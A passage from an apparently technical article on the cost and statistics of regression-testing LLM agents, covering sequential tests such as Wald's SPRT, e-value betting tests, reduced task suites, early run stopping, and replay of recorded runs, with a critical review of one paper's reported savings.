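Model providers also limit how many requests and tokens a customer can send per minute. The browser agent's times leave out any waiting caused by these limits. The example coding agent makes 40 requests and sends 88,000 new tokens per run, not counting text it reads from the cache. For 5,000 runs, that is 200,000 requests and 440 million new tokens. If the provider allowed 2 million tokens per minute and did not count cached text, the check would take at least 220 minutes, no matter how many machines the team rented. At the same limit,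 215 runs would take about nine and a half minutes.

A team can ask for a higher rate limit or spread its tests over the night. If the tests share a rate limit with the live product, a large check during the day could slow the service for customers.

For a cheap agent, the time developers spend waiting may cost more than the runs. At CircleCI's figure of $1.50 per minute of developer time, a ten-minute wait costs $15, as much as 5,000 runs of the $0.003 agent. Developers can work on something else in the meantime, but they may have to return to a change they had put aside.

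### Agents that are already cheap to test

Some developers already test small agents repeatedly for very little money. In *I tested 5 AI agents 100 times each*, Potenza ran five agents with common designs 100 times on each of four test cases. The average cost per run ranged from $0.003 to $0.141, and all 2,000 runs cost about $98. The most reliable agent, which answers questions from retrieved documents, passed 91% of its 400 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 87.8% to 93.4%. At the same prices, AgentAssay's 5,000 runs would cost between $15 and $705.

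In *Day 27｜門檻訂成五次全過，重跑要花多少錢*, the developer rara7777 (2026) calculated the cost of testing an agent that turns work requests into clear task descriptions. Forty-five completed runs on GPT-5.4 mini cost about $0.15 and took just over three minutes. A planned gate would run each of 16 test cases five times for each prompt change, which would cost about $0.27 and take five and a half minutes. At the same rate, 5,000 runs would cost only $17 but take almost six hours.

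That gate costs little partly because it provides only a weak guarantee. It requires all 80 runs to pass, so it would block an agent with a 99% pass rate on every case about 55% of the time. It would also miss a case whose pass rate had fallen to 80% about a third of the time. The gate is not yet in use, and the agent has a more basic problem, since it passed only 3 of the 45 runs.

Large companies also run big suites often. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studies a data-analysis agent at Meta with tens of thousands of monthly users. Its developers ran a benchmark of 519 questions 574 times in 52 days. That is about 11 rounds and roughly 5,000 answered questions a day, as many runs as one of AgentAssay's checks. Each round asks every question only once, so it tests the average pass rate, not individual questions. If that rate was around 90%, comparing one round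 of each version would detect a fall of about 6 points.

A pass takes about three hours, which is too slow to run while a developer waits. Full passes were also costly, so She and Lin looked for ways to run fewer questions. A company with a large budget can still test at this scale.

Researchers who test many expensive agents usually can't afford to repeat their runs. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) ran each model once per task because repeated runs across dozens of models would be "prohibitively costly". Hugging Face estimates that running the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times instead of once would cost about $320,000. A company tests only its own agent, so its bill is much smaller, but it pays again for every release.

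### When a check pays for itself

An expensive check can still be worth buying if a bad release would cost more. The check pays for itself when:

C < q × (1 − β) × L

C is the cost of the check, q is the probability that the candidate has a regression, 1 − β is the check's power to detect it, and L is the loss the company avoids by catching the regression before release. L doesn't include losses that would happen anyway, or any harm after the company would have noticed the problem without the check.

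Suppose the support agent handles 1,000 requests a day and its pass rate falls from 90% to 80%. That causes 100 extra failures a day. If each failure costs $5 in staff time and the company would take four days to notice the drop, the loss is $2,000. If one release in 20 has such a regression and the test catches 90% of them, a check saves an average of $90 per release (0.05 × 0.9 × $2,000).

On Claude Fable 5.2, at 14 cents per run, checking the average costs about $30 and pays for itself. Checking each scenario takes 10,750 runs in total and costs about $1,500, which is more than the check is worth. The same 10,750 runs cost about $22 on Claude Haiku 5.5, at 0.2 cents per run. At 50,000 requests a day, a check would be worth $4,500, more than either option costs on either model.

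False alarms also cost money. If an engineer spends four hours investigating each one, at $1.50 per minute, a false-alarm rate of 5% adds about $17 to the average cost of a check. For the agent that costs $0.003 per run, that is 26 times the cost of the 215 runs.

| Cost of the check | Example | Loss needed to justify it at q = 5% | Loss needed at q = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.65 | Average of the $0.003 agent | $14 | $2 |
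| $323 | Average of the $1.50 agent | $7,167 | $1,194 |
| $2,580 | Average of the $12 agent | $57,333 | $9,556 |
| $16,125 | Each scenario of the $1.50 agent | $358,333 | $59,722 |
| $129,000 | Each scenario of the $12 agent | $2.9 million | $477,778 |

The table assumes 90% power and leaves out false alarms. A 30% chance of a regression might be a reasonable estimate when a team switches to a new model, but it is probably too high for a small edit to the instructions. A company could therefore reasonably pay for a large check the few times a year it changes models without paying for one on every edit.

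Shipping more often makes each check less valuable. Suppose a team introduces one 10-point regression a month, whether it releases four times or 210 times. Checking the average of the $1.50 agent before every release costs $1,290 a month with weekly releases and $67,725 with ten a day. The weekly checks pay for themselves if the regression would cost more than about $1,400, but checking ten releases a day does so only if it would cost more than about $75,000. The team could instead run one check each night on all of that day's changes for $6,773 a month, but a bad change could then affect customers for up to a day before the check caught it.

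The hardest part of the calculation is estimating q and L. A team can roughly estimate q from its past releases, but only if it noticed the regressions. Zhang and colleagues describe a change meant to stop the food-ordering agent from placing orders without the customer's confirmation. Afterwards, the agent failed to place confirmed orders in about half of the conversations in the affected period. The overall score from an automated judge barely moved, and people found the problem only by reviewing the conversations.

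If customers confirmed $10,000 of orders a day through such an agent, a failure like this could cost up to $5,000 a day. Detecting a fall from 90% to 40% in one scenario takes only about 12 trials per version, which would cost $18 for a new version of the agent that costs $1.50 per trial. But the company had no automated test for that step, so running its existing tests more times would not have found the problem.

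## Can better statistics reduce the number of trials?

A test that stops as soon as the results are clear needs, on average, about half as many trials as one that sets the number in advance. Checking whether an agent's success rate has fallen from 90% to 80% against a fixed requirement takes 102 trials if the number is set in advance, and the team runs all of them even if the first ten fail. In a *sequential test*, the team checks each result as it arrives and would block that agent after the fifth failure. Some recent papers report much larger savings, but most of these depend on what the new method is compared with.

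### Wald's test, step by step

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) in the 1940s. It weighs two hypotheses against each other, here that the agent still passes 90% of the time and that it now passes only 80%. After every trial, the test updates a running score called the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the second hypothesis explains the results so far:

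Λ = passes × ln(0.80 / 0.90) + failures × ln(0.20 / 0.10)

Each pass lowers the score by 0.118, because a pass is slightly more likely at a 90% pass rate than at 80%. Each failure raises it by 0.693, because a failure is twice as likely at 80%. One failure therefore cancels out about six passes.

The score starts at 0, and testing continues until it reaches one of two boundaries. With α at 5% and β at 10%, these are:

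- ln(β / (1 − α)) = ln(0.10 / 0.95) = −2.25, where the agent passes
- ln((1 − β) / α) = ln(0.90 / 0.05) = 2.89, where the gate blocks it

An agent that succeeds in 20 straight trials brings the score to −2.36 and passes the test. With one failure it needs 26 trials to pass, and with two it needs 33. Five failures in a row bring the score to 3.47 and block the agent.

The average number of trials is the average final score divided by the average change per trial. For an agent that still passes 90% of the time, the average change per trial is 0.9 × (−0.118) + 0.1 × 0.693, or −0.0367. The score ends at the lower boundary 95% of the time and at the upper one 5% of the time, so the average final score is −1.99. Dividing −1.99 by −0.0367 gives about 54 trials. For an agent that has fallen to 80%, the average change is 0.0444 and the average final score is 2.38, which again gives about 54.

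Bhardwaj uses the same formulas but gives 52 trials for the unchanged agent and 34 for the one that got worse. The 34 is an error, so the saving in trials on a 10-point regression is about half, not the 69% the paper reports.

### When the true rate is something else

An agent's true pass rate is rarely exactly 90% or 80%. The table uses Wald's approximation to estimate the average number of trials at other rates. The true averages are up to about 10% higher because the last trial usually moves the score slightly past the boundary.

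| True pass rate | Average trials | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | Pass |
| 95% | 29 | Pass |
| 90% | 54 | Pass (95% of the time) |
| 85.5% | 80 | Close to a coin toss |
| 80% | 54 | Block (90% of the time) |
| 70% | 23 | Block |

The test takes the most trials, and so costs the most, when the true pass rate is between the two hypotheses. At about 85.5%, the effects of passes and failures on the score cancel out on average, so the score reaches a boundary only by chance. The gate then blocks the agent a little over 40% of the time. This isn't necessarily a problem, since the team accepted a 5-point fall when it set δ at 10 points, but the verdict may change from one release to the next.

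The number of trials also varies widely around these averages. For an agent at 90%, about half of all tests finish within 40 trials, but about one in ten needs more than the 102 trials of the fixed plan. A team can cap the number of trials to limit spending, but tests that reach the cap without an answer are inconclusive.

Stopping early also saves less time than money. Suppose a team tests 50 scenarios side by side, running one trial of each at a time. The check ends only when every scenario has finished, and at least one will almost certainly need more than 102 trials. The browser agent described earlier takes four minutes per run, so its check would last more than six and a half hours. The fixed plan would use almost twice as many runs but finish sooner on the same 50 workers.

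Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates has a lower average number of trials at either of the two hypotheses. If a team records only pass or fail and keeps α, β and δ the same, newer methods can't bring the average below 54 trials for an agent with a 90% or 80% pass rate. They can make stopping more flexible or get more information out of each run.

### Looking early without raising false alarms

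Without boundaries like Wald's, checking the results of a 5% test at five evenly spaced points raises the false-alarm rate to about 14%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps checking the p-value forever is certain to find a "significant" result, even if nothing has changed. In a simulated leaderboard from *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026), evaluators who stopped at the first favorable result declared a difference between equal players 61% of the time.

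AgentAssay's release gate, as Bhardwaj describes it, runs trials until Wald's test says to stop, then applies the regression rule meant for a fixed number of trials. That rule passes a candidate only if the sample was large enough for 90% power, which takes about 215 trials per version when the baseline is measured. A candidate whose trials stopped after 20 straight passes would therefore be marked inconclusive and sent to a person for review. A gate that uses Wald's test to decide when to stop should also use it to reach the verdict.

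Group sequential tests are a compromise for teams that run trials in batches. The team decides in advance how many times it will look at the results, and at each look it uses a stricter cutoff than a single test would need. With five looks and a two-sided α of 5%, a common version due to Pocock raises the cutoff from 1.96 to 2.41 standard errors. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to the stored results of 206 vision-language models. Stopping once a model's score was known to within 2.5 points saved 80% of the evaluation cost. However, the models answered benchmark questions rather than acting as agents, and the saving is relative to running the entire benchmark, which was far larger than this precision required.

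### Bayesian stopping rules

A Bayesian test starts with a probability distribution for the pass rate and updates it after each result. The team can stop testing when the distribution is narrow enough. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, presents optstop, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that works this way. By default it uses a 97% credible interval, the range that contains the true rate with 97% probability according to the model. In the experiments, testing stopped when this interval was less than 5 percentage points wide. A fallback rule stops testing when further trials barely narrow the interval.

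Pilditch tested the tool in nine settings, most of them with 200 questions and ten runs of each, for a total of 2,000 trials. Every trial was run, and the tool recorded when it would have stopped. It would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the trials, and its scores differed from those of the full runs by 0.6 points on average. When answers were marked right or wrong, which is closest to an agent's pass or fail, it would have skipped 59% to 84%. Each trial was a single model call, such as answering a science question or writing a text.

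For a release gate, a pass-or-fail decision matters more than a precise score. If a scenario requires 90% and the agent's true rate has fallen to 60%, Wald's test would block it after about 14 trials. Narrowing an ordinary 97% interval to a width of 5 points would take about 1,800, unless the fallback rule ended the test first. The tool also stops less readily when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, to avoid missing rare successes. For a reliable agent, failures are the rare events, so a team would have to count failures as successes to get the same protection.

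Bhardwaj proposes a Bayesian rule based on the probability that the candidate's pass rate is more than δ below the baseline's. The rule blocks the candidate if this probability is above 95% and passes it if it is below 10%. When the true regression is exactly δ, the calculated probability is about equally likely to land anywhere between 0% and 100%. With δ set to 10 points, the rule would therefore block a 10-point regression only about 5% of the time, no matter how many trials the team ran. It reliably blocks only regressions clearly larger than δ, so a team that wants to catch 10-point regressions has to set δ below 10 points.

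### Tests that stay valid whenever they stop

Wald's test requires the team to continue until the score reaches a boundary. A newer family of tests keeps its guarantee even if the team stops early, for example because the budget runs out, or resumes testing later. These tests use *e-values*, which are easiest to understand as winnings in a betting game.

Suppose the team starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the agent still passes at least 90% of the time. Each failure doubles the team's money, and each pass multiplies it by 0.889 (0.80 / 0.90). If the true rate is exactly 90%, the game is fair, because 0.9 × 0.889 + 0.1 × 2 = 1. A player in a fair game has at most a 5% chance of ever turning $1 into $20, a result known as Ville's inequality. The gate can therefore block the agent as soon as the team's money reaches $20, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5% however often the team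 checks the results.

The winnings are Wald's likelihood ratio before taking the logarithm, as Zhou and colleagues note. Five straight failures again block the agent. This bet has no way to pass an agent, so one that hasn't changed would slowly lose the team's money without ever getting a verdict. The team can add a second bet against the claim that the pass rate is 80% or lower, where each pass earns 12.5% and each failure loses half the money. If the team passes the agent when this second bet's winnings reach $10, the chance of missing a 10-point fall is at most 10%, and 20 straight passes are again enough. Zhou and colleagues use a similar pair of tests to decide whether an AI system fails or passes an audit, and their tests sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 observations.

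*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares a candidate version with the existing one by betting on the candidate. Both attempt the same tasks, and the test ignores tasks where both succeed or both fail. The winnings grow by half whenever only the candidate succeeds and shrink by half whenever only the existing version does. The candidate replaces the existing version if the winnings reach $20, which takes at least eight wins. The paper tested this method on small language models improving their own instructions for math and science questions. These are agents only in a loose sense, since each answer was a single model call.

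When no real improvement was available, the usual practice of keeping any change that raised the score accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, while PACE accepted fewer than one. PACE also used about 18% fewer evaluations. But it rejects any candidate that it can't show to be better, so it would block a harmless change to the support agent's greeting. A release gate would have to do the opposite and accept a candidate unless the tests show it to be worse.

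A test with this flexibility can need more data to detect the same difference. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), a test that stays valid whenever testing stops could not separate five of nine pairs of neighboring models on a leaderboard, while an ordinary test on the same data could not separate four. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) compares a sequential test with a fixed-sample rule for AI systems that act in physical environments. The sequential test used 2.4 times as much data in one comparison, and the paper concludes that the fixed rule is cheaper when the budget is set in advance.

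### Seventy-four times fewer hands

Outside AgentAssay's own experiments, the largest saving in these papers, and the only one measured on LLM agents in action, comes from poker. Li and colleagues analyzed 71,439 hands played by 15 configurations of LLM agents. In their setup, each hand costs between $0.07 and $0.30. Correcting the results for luck reduced the number of hands needed to measure an agent's winnings to a given precision by a median factor of 74.

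Both sides of this comparison used the same stopping rule, so the saving comes from the correction. Whenever a card is dealt or the agent acts, the correction estimates how much better or worse the outcome was than the average of the possible outcomes, and removes the difference. This cut the variance by a median factor of 54. With a stricter interval, designed to give an exact guarantee in small samples, the median saving was only a factor of 1.37.

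The correction requires the probability of every possible card and action at the points where it applies. A poker platform can supply these, but a team testing a support agent on a hosted model usually doesn't know the probability of each action the agent might have taken. The team would also need a good estimate of how each action affects the chance of success.

*CELEUS* (2026) reports a more typical saving. Its method selects which benchmark answers to grade and needs 54% to 62% fewer graded answers than earlier methods. But it requires the tested model's output for every question before it starts, so it reduces only the cost of grading. That could be useful when people grade the results, but it would do little for an agent whose runs are the main expense.

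| Method | What it tested | Reported saving | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arviv and colleagues | Single calls to vision-language models | 80% of evaluation cost | The whole benchmark |
| Pilditch | Single model calls | 57–97% of trials | Ten runs of every question |
| ZayxShawn | Small models answering questions | About 18% of evaluations | Scoring each change on every question |
| *CELEUS* | Single model calls | 54–62% of graded answers | Earlier methods of choosing answers |
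| Li and colleagues | LLM agents playing poker | 74 times fewer hands | The same test without the correction for luck |

### Starting from earlier results

A team that tests every release may be able to shorten each test by using results from earlier ones. Bhardwaj proposes a *warm start*, in which Wald's score begins at the value it would have had after the previous version's trials. If that version passed 18 of 20 trials, the new test starts at −0.73, which saves about 20 trials for an unchanged agent.

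But those trials are evidence about the old version, and the test is meant to find out whether the new one is different. The head start makes it easier for a worse candidate to pass. The table uses Wald's approximation to estimate how often the test would miss a candidate whose true rate has fallen to 80%.

| Previous version's results | Starting score | Chance of missing the regression |
|---|---|---|
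| None | 0 | 10% |
| 18 of 20 passed | −0.73 | 21% |
| 19 of 20 passed | −1.54 | 49% |
| 20 of 20 passed | −2.36 | 100% |

In the last row, the starting score is already past the boundary of −2.25, so the candidate passes without any trials. The same happens if the old version passed 90 of 100 trials. The candidate gets fewer trials when the old version did better.

Bhardwaj says the error rates hold if the two versions' pass rates differ by no more than δ/2. A team can't know this in advance, because it is running the test to detect a difference of δ. According to the paper's appendix, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 37% in the worst case, instead of 5%, when the old results are misleading. A warm start is safe if the old results come from the same version, such as when a team resumes a test it interrupted the night before.

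Old results can also help a team plan a test without counting as evidence about the new version. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses earlier models' results to predict which questions a new model will get right, then uses these predictions to choose which questions to ask. If the predictions are wrong, the interval for the new model's score is still valid, but the test takes longer. The gains are uncertain because choosing questions at random sometimes worked better.

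### Behavioral fingerprints

A pass/fail result gives one bit of information about a run, but the trace contains much more. Bhardwaj turns each trace into a *behavioral fingerprint*, a list of 14 numbers. The numbers describe which tools and types of action the agent used, how many steps it took, how long and complex its answer was, whether it hit errors and recovered from them, and what the run cost.

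Hotelling's T² test then compares the average fingerprints of the two versions:

T² = (n_b × n_c / (n_b + n_c)) × (f_b − f_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f_b − f_c)

Here f_b and f_c are the average fingerprints of the baseline and the candidate, n_b and n_c are the numbers of runs, and S is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to features that vary a lot anyway and avoids counting the same change twice when two features, such as steps and cost, move together. With only one feature, T² is the square of the familiar t-statistic. Before computing T², AgentAssay compresses the fingerprint to the few combinations of features that account for 95% of the variation.

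Measurements like these can reveal a change in fewer runs than pass rates can. Suppose the support agent takes 8 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and a new version takes 9. Detecting this difference with 90% power takes about 47 runs of each version, compared with 215 for a 10-point fall in pass rate. Adding features that haven't changed weakens the test, though. With four of them alongside the step count, detecting the same difference would take about 75 runs.

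The main weakness of a fingerprint test is that a change in behavior isn't necessarily a regression. The extra step might be a new check of the company's refund policy that the team added on purpose, and the test would flag that release every time. The test can also miss the failure the company fears most. If the new version refunds $150 instead of $100 but calls the same tools in the same order, its fingerprint is practically identical.

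Bhardwaj argues that the fingerprint test never needs more trials than a pass-rate test if any other behavior changes along with the pass rate. The proof assumes the pass rate is one of the numbers in the fingerprint, but the paper doesn't list it among the features. Fingerprints are therefore better for deciding which scenarios to examine than for deciding whether to block a release.

### Letting the agent's variation set the budget

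AgentAssay also uses fingerprints to choose the number of trials. The team first runs the agent about ten times. If the fingerprints hardly vary, AgentAssay classifies the agent as stable and plans 15 to 25 trials instead of 100. According to Bhardwaj, this reduces the number of trials for stable agents by a factor of four to seven.

The number of trials a pass-rate test needs depends on p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, and variation in fingerprints is a poor substitute for that quantity. An agent could follow the same eight steps every time and still choose the wrong refund amount in one run out of ten. Its fingerprints would be stable, but measuring them would not reduce the number of trials needed to detect a 10-point fall in its pass rate.

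The guarantee is also weaker than the identical error rates the paper claims. Under its theorem, both rates can rise by half, to 7.5% and 15%, because ten runs give only a rough estimate of the variance.

### Five approaches compared

Bhardwaj tested these ideas with four models on shopping, customer support and coding tasks. The results appear to show that a team can make testing both cheaper and more sensitive:

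| Approach | Average trials | Average cost | Reported power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of trials | 100 | $0.287 | 0.00 |
| Wald's test | 22 | $0.064 | 0.00 |
| Wald's test and fingerprints | 20.3 | $0.059 | 0.86 |
| The same with an adaptive budget | 20.3 | $0.058 | 0.86 |
| Full system, using stored traces | 0 | $0.000 | 0.94 |

However, every agent passed every trial, and the experiment did not introduce any regression. Wald's test always took 22 trials because, with an expected pass rate close to 100% and a δ of 10 points, it reaches its lower boundary after exactly 22 straight passes. The 78% saving is therefore the best case for an agent that passes. For an agent with a 90% pass rate, the saving would be about half.

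Even for near-perfect agents, most of the 78% saving comes from using a 100-trial plan as the comparison. Detecting a fall from 99% to 89% against a fixed requirement takes only about 32 trials, and stopping after 22 saves about a third of those.

Bhardwaj uses "power" here to mean the share of comparisons in which a test detected any change in behavior, harmful or not. The pass-rate tests had a power of zero, which was correct because there was no regression to find. The paper gives the power of fingerprints as 0.86 in one place and 0.79 in another. It doesn't describe a change between the two sets of runs. If both came from the same agent under the same conditions, 0.86 would be the false-alarm rate. Bhardwaj says that experiments with deliberate regressions are in preparation, and these would show whether fingerprints can detect harm.

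The adaptive budget, which the paper credits with a four- to sevenfold reduction, saved nothing measurable here. It left the average at 20.3 trials.

The number of trials the paper reports also doesn't match the comparison it describes. Each approach was repeated 25 times for each of ten combinations of model and task, or 250 times in all. At 100 trials per repetition, the fixed approach alone would take 25,000 trials, and the four approaches that run the agent would take more than 40,000. But the paper reports only 7,605 trials in total, and 5,250 of those belong to other experiments, which leaves 2,355 for this comparison.

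One explanation is that the repetitions reused the same runs, in which case they were not independent, although the paper says they were. Another is that the total is wrong. The paper also reports using 12.4 million tokens, enough for tens of thousands of trials at the measured 106 to 561 tokens per trial. Either way, the comparison can't show how much a team would save on an agent that sometimes fails.

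### The saving at fixed error rates

Wald's test gives a realistic estimate of the saving for a team that keeps α, β and δ the same. The table compares Wald's test with the fixed plans for a fall from 90% to 80%. The rows for 50 scenarios include the Bonferroni correction, which sets α to 0.1% for each scenario. To compare two versions, the team runs them in pairs and, as in PACE, counts only the pairs in which one version passes and the other fails.

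| Test | Trials in the fixed plan | Average if nothing has changed | Average if the rate has fallen to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scenario, fixed requirement | 102 | 54 | 54 |
| One scenario, measured baseline (per version) | 215 | 138 | 120 |
| Each of 50 scenarios, fixed requirement | 208 | 62 | 133 |
| Each of 50 scenarios, measured baseline (per version) | 478 | 159 | 299 |

The saving is largest for big suites, where fixed plans need the most trials. The stricter α for these suites raises the upper boundary from 2.89 to 6.80 but hardly moves the lower one. The average number of trials for an unchanged scenario therefore rises only from 54 to 62, while the fixed plan goes from 102 to 208. Most scenarios don't change in most releases, so a team that checks 50 scenarios against a fixed requirement would usually need about 3,100 runs instead of 10,400, or 70% fewer.

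The reduction in runs makes a large difference for a cheap agent, but an expensive one would still cost too much to test in a routine pipeline. At $1.50 per run, the check would cost about $4,700 instead of $15,600. At $12 per run, it would still cost about $37,000. Running both versions afresh to compare them takes about 15,900 runs instead of 47,800, which would cost about $191,000 at $12 per run.

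## Can runs be skipped, shortened or made cheaper?

A team that already uses a sequential test can lower its bill further, without weakening the test, by sharing cached text between runs and using slower, half-price processing. Smaller suites, shortened runs, recorded runs and cheaper models can save more, but they change what the test can detect.

### Fewer scenarios

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes running new agents only on tasks with a past pass rate between 30% and 70%. Tasks that almost all agents solve, or almost none do, are little help in working out which agent is better. In item response theory, which test designers use to choose exam questions, the information a question gives about ability is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. This is highest when p is 50%.

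On seven benchmarks, this filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. It cut TAU-bench Airline, the customer-service benchmark, from 50 tasks to 28 and saved a median of $9.80 per agent. Agents' rankings on the 28 tasks correlated at about 0.95 with their rankings on all 50. An eighth benchmark, SciCode, had only four tasks in the middle range, too few for the method to work.

Preserving a ranking is much easier than detecting a regression. A leaderboard contains many pairs of agents whose scores are far apart, and a small suite can put those in the right order, but a release test compares two versions whose scores are usually close. The 28-task and 50-task rankings also agree partly because the 28 tasks count toward both. If all the agents were equally good and differed only by luck, the ranking on a random 28 of the 50 tasks would still have a correlation of roughly 0.7 with the ranking on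 all 50.

Even the full benchmarks can't separate agents with similar pass rates. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) compared agents that had mostly attempted each task once. On the 50 tasks of TAU-bench Airline, two agents' true pass rates would have to differ by about 30 points for a paired test to detect the gap 80% of the time. In the best case, where one agent passes six tasks that the other fails and their results otherwise match, the test can establish a gap of 12 points. With 28 tasks, the same six-task difference would be a gap of 21 points.

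A reduced task suite preserves agents' rankings better than their scores. When Ndzomga tested agents whose harness had not been used to choose the tasks, the best subsets explained 65% of the variation in full scores, down from 90% in the easiest setting. He recommends reporting only rankings from the reduced suite and not using it where absolute scores matter. That would rule out using it for a release gate that requires a 90% pass rate.

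For a release gate, the filter also removes the wrong scenarios. The support agent's suite has 40 scenarios that pass 97.5% of the time and 10 that pass 60% of the time. The filter would keep only the 10 and remove the 40 that customers already rely on. If a new prompt broke the refund limit in one of those 40, the gate would miss it because it would never run that scenario. If all 50 scenarios passed 90% of the time, the filter would remove them all.

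Scenarios with mid-range pass rates are still useful as an early warning of a general decline. Suppose a worse model cuts the odds of success in every scenario by the same factor, so that a 90% pass rate falls to 80% and a 50% pass rate falls to 31%. Detecting the drop takes 215 trials per version in the 90% scenario but only about 107 in the 50% scenario. A team could run its harder scenarios first and skip the rest if the candidate has clearly gotten worse. It would still need to run the reliable scenarios before approving a release.

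Removing scenarios may not cut costs in proportion to the number removed. Srinivasan and Menzies found that an attempt at one of the hardest tasks in a 48-task version of SWE-bench cost $4.38 on average, compared with $2.59 for a middle-range task. Dropping the hardest tasks from a benchmark therefore saves more than the task count suggests, while a company that drops its easiest scenarios probably saves less. Estimating the cost of the whole benchmark from middle-range tasks alone gave a figure about 20% too low.

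Much larger reductions are possible for older question-and-answer benchmarks. Hugging Face describes a 100- to 200-fold cut in the computing needed for HELM, a broad set of language-model tests, with nearly the same ranking. Another method estimated scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 100 of its 14,000 questions with an error of about 2%. For agents, Hugging Face puts the reduction at 2- to 3.5-fold. Agent suites have only dozens or hundreds of tasks to begin with, so there is less repetition to remove, and each remaining task still takes a full run.

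Choosing among many agents also offers bigger savings than comparing two. Srinivasan and Menzies replayed 34 stored runs of coding agents using successive halving, a method that spends a little on every agent, drops the lower-scoring half and repeats. For $354, compared with $5,400 for running everything, the method had an 80% chance of picking an affordable agent that was statistically level with the best one. This could help a company choose between dozens of model and prompt combinations. But a release test starts with only two versions, and a candidate that is statistically level on 48 tasks could still be much worse.

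### Stopping a run before it ends

Many agents keep working after they have effectively succeeded or failed. Shi and colleagues describe a coding agent that fixed a bug at step 23, then spent another 22 steps testing the patch without changing it. Their tool, EarlyEval, is meant to detect when the outcome is effectively settled and stop the run.

EarlyEval stops a run once the predicted probability of success or failure reaches a preset threshold, and records the predicted result as the score. It uses two sets of decision trees, one to predict success and one to predict failure, trained on other agents' runs of the same tasks, where the outcomes are known. After each step, both sets estimate a probability from inputs that include the number of edits and errors so far, repeated actions, the text of recent tool results and, where available, the overlap with a correct solution.

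Shi and colleagues tested the tool on agents it had not been trained on. These are the results at the thresholds they recommend, with both predictors in use:

| Benchmark | Steps saved | Input tokens saved | Average error in an agent's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 26.0% | 32.7% | 1.1 points |
| Terminal-Bench, unfamiliar model | 25.4% | 42.7% | 2.1 points |
| Terminal-Bench, unfamiliar harness | 17.7% | 29.2% | 2.0 points |
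| Toolathlon (tool use) | 23.0% | 44.1% | 0.9 points |

The failure predictor alone saved as little as 13% of steps with an unfamiliar harness. Across the benchmarks, 89% to 97% of the predictions were correct. The savings on SWE-bench Verified would lower the cost of a run by about 28% for the example coding agent on Claude Fable 5.2.

On SWE-bench Verified, EarlyEval stopped 20.4% of runs early and counted them as passes. It was wrong about 6.1% of those, so 1.2% of all runs counted as passes when they would have failed. It stopped another 14.4% early and counted them as failures. It was wrong about 3.3% of those, so 0.5% of all runs counted as failures when they would have passed. Together, these errors made the average pass rate about 0.8 points too high.

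Early stopping shifts scores by different amounts for different agents, so the errors may not cancel when a team compares two versions. Gemini 3 Pro's score came out 1.4 points too low and Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0.2 points too low. On Terminal-Bench, the same Claude model lost 4.6 points in one harness and 1.2 in another. If a baseline and candidate differed by that much, early stopping could hide a 3-point regression or show one that didn't exist, and more trials would make the result more precise without correcting the error. Two versions of one agent are probably more alike than these agents, but a team would have to run some of its tests to the end to check whether their errors are similar.

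A new kind of failure is even harder to catch. Suppose a coding agent's pass rate falls from 90% to 80% because its patches now break an unrelated feature, and the runs look successful until the final tests. If the tool stops one in five of these newly failing runs early and counts them as passes, the pass rate appears to fall by 8 points instead of 10. Detecting an 8-point fall takes about 318 runs per version instead of 215. At 72% of the usual price, 318 shortened runs cost as much as 229 full ones, so early stopping makes the test more expensive.

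Using only the failure predictor avoids recording failures as successes, but the predictor will have few runs to stop if the agent passes 90% of the time. Short runs are also a problem, because EarlyEval discards training traces with fewer than 10 steps and the support agent finishes in eight. Shi and colleagues recommend EarlyEval for comparisons during development and full runs for final scores.

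A team can safely stop a run whose result is already certain. Once the support agent has refunded $150 against a $100 limit, the run can no longer pass. A simple rule in the test harness can end the run there, with no risk of predicting the result wrongly. However, this saves money only on failed runs.

### Checking traces the team already has

Some questions don't require new runs. Bhardwaj proposes checking stored traces from production or earlier tests to find broken rules and see which tools and paths the agent has used. For example, a program could search the support agent's logs for refunds above $100, which would cost almost nothing.

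Checking production logs is a very cheap way to look for rare failures in the current version. Showing that an agent breaks a rule in fewer than 0.1% of runs takes about 3,000 clean runs. These would cost about $430 as new tests on Fable 5.2, but an agent with 1,000 requests a day produces 3,000 runs in three days. A violation in a trace proves that the agent can break the rule, but a clean log is weaker evidence because it only covers the requests customers sent. If hardly any of them argued for a larger refund, the log provides little evidence of how the agent handles such arguments.

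Bhardwaj also lists metamorphic tests as free. These check whether related inputs, such as the same complaint with and without a typo, give consistent results. But they are free only if the store already contains both versions. Production logs will rarely have both, and creating the missing one means running the agent.

Stored traces can't show whether a new version has regressed, because they come from the old one. Bhardwaj acknowledges this and says the candidate needs new runs even when the baseline's can be reused. Yet he reports a 100% saving for his "full system", with no live runs. Without runs of a candidate, that system could compare only behavior already on record, so the result can't support a claim of savings on release tests.

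### Replaying a recorded failure

Recorded runs are more useful when the team has changed ordinary code around the model. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool that records the input and output each time an agent calls a model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. A developer can then replay the run, taking some outputs from the recording and running other parts live with new code.

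In one example, a customer wanted to sell about $1,000 of stock, but a trading agent read the amount as a number of shares and sold 1,000 of them, worth about $190,000. To test a fix, Chronicle sends the model's original, mistaken request to the new version of the trading tool. The test passes if the tool blocks the order. A live model might not repeat the mistake, and then the developer would not know whether the fix had worked.

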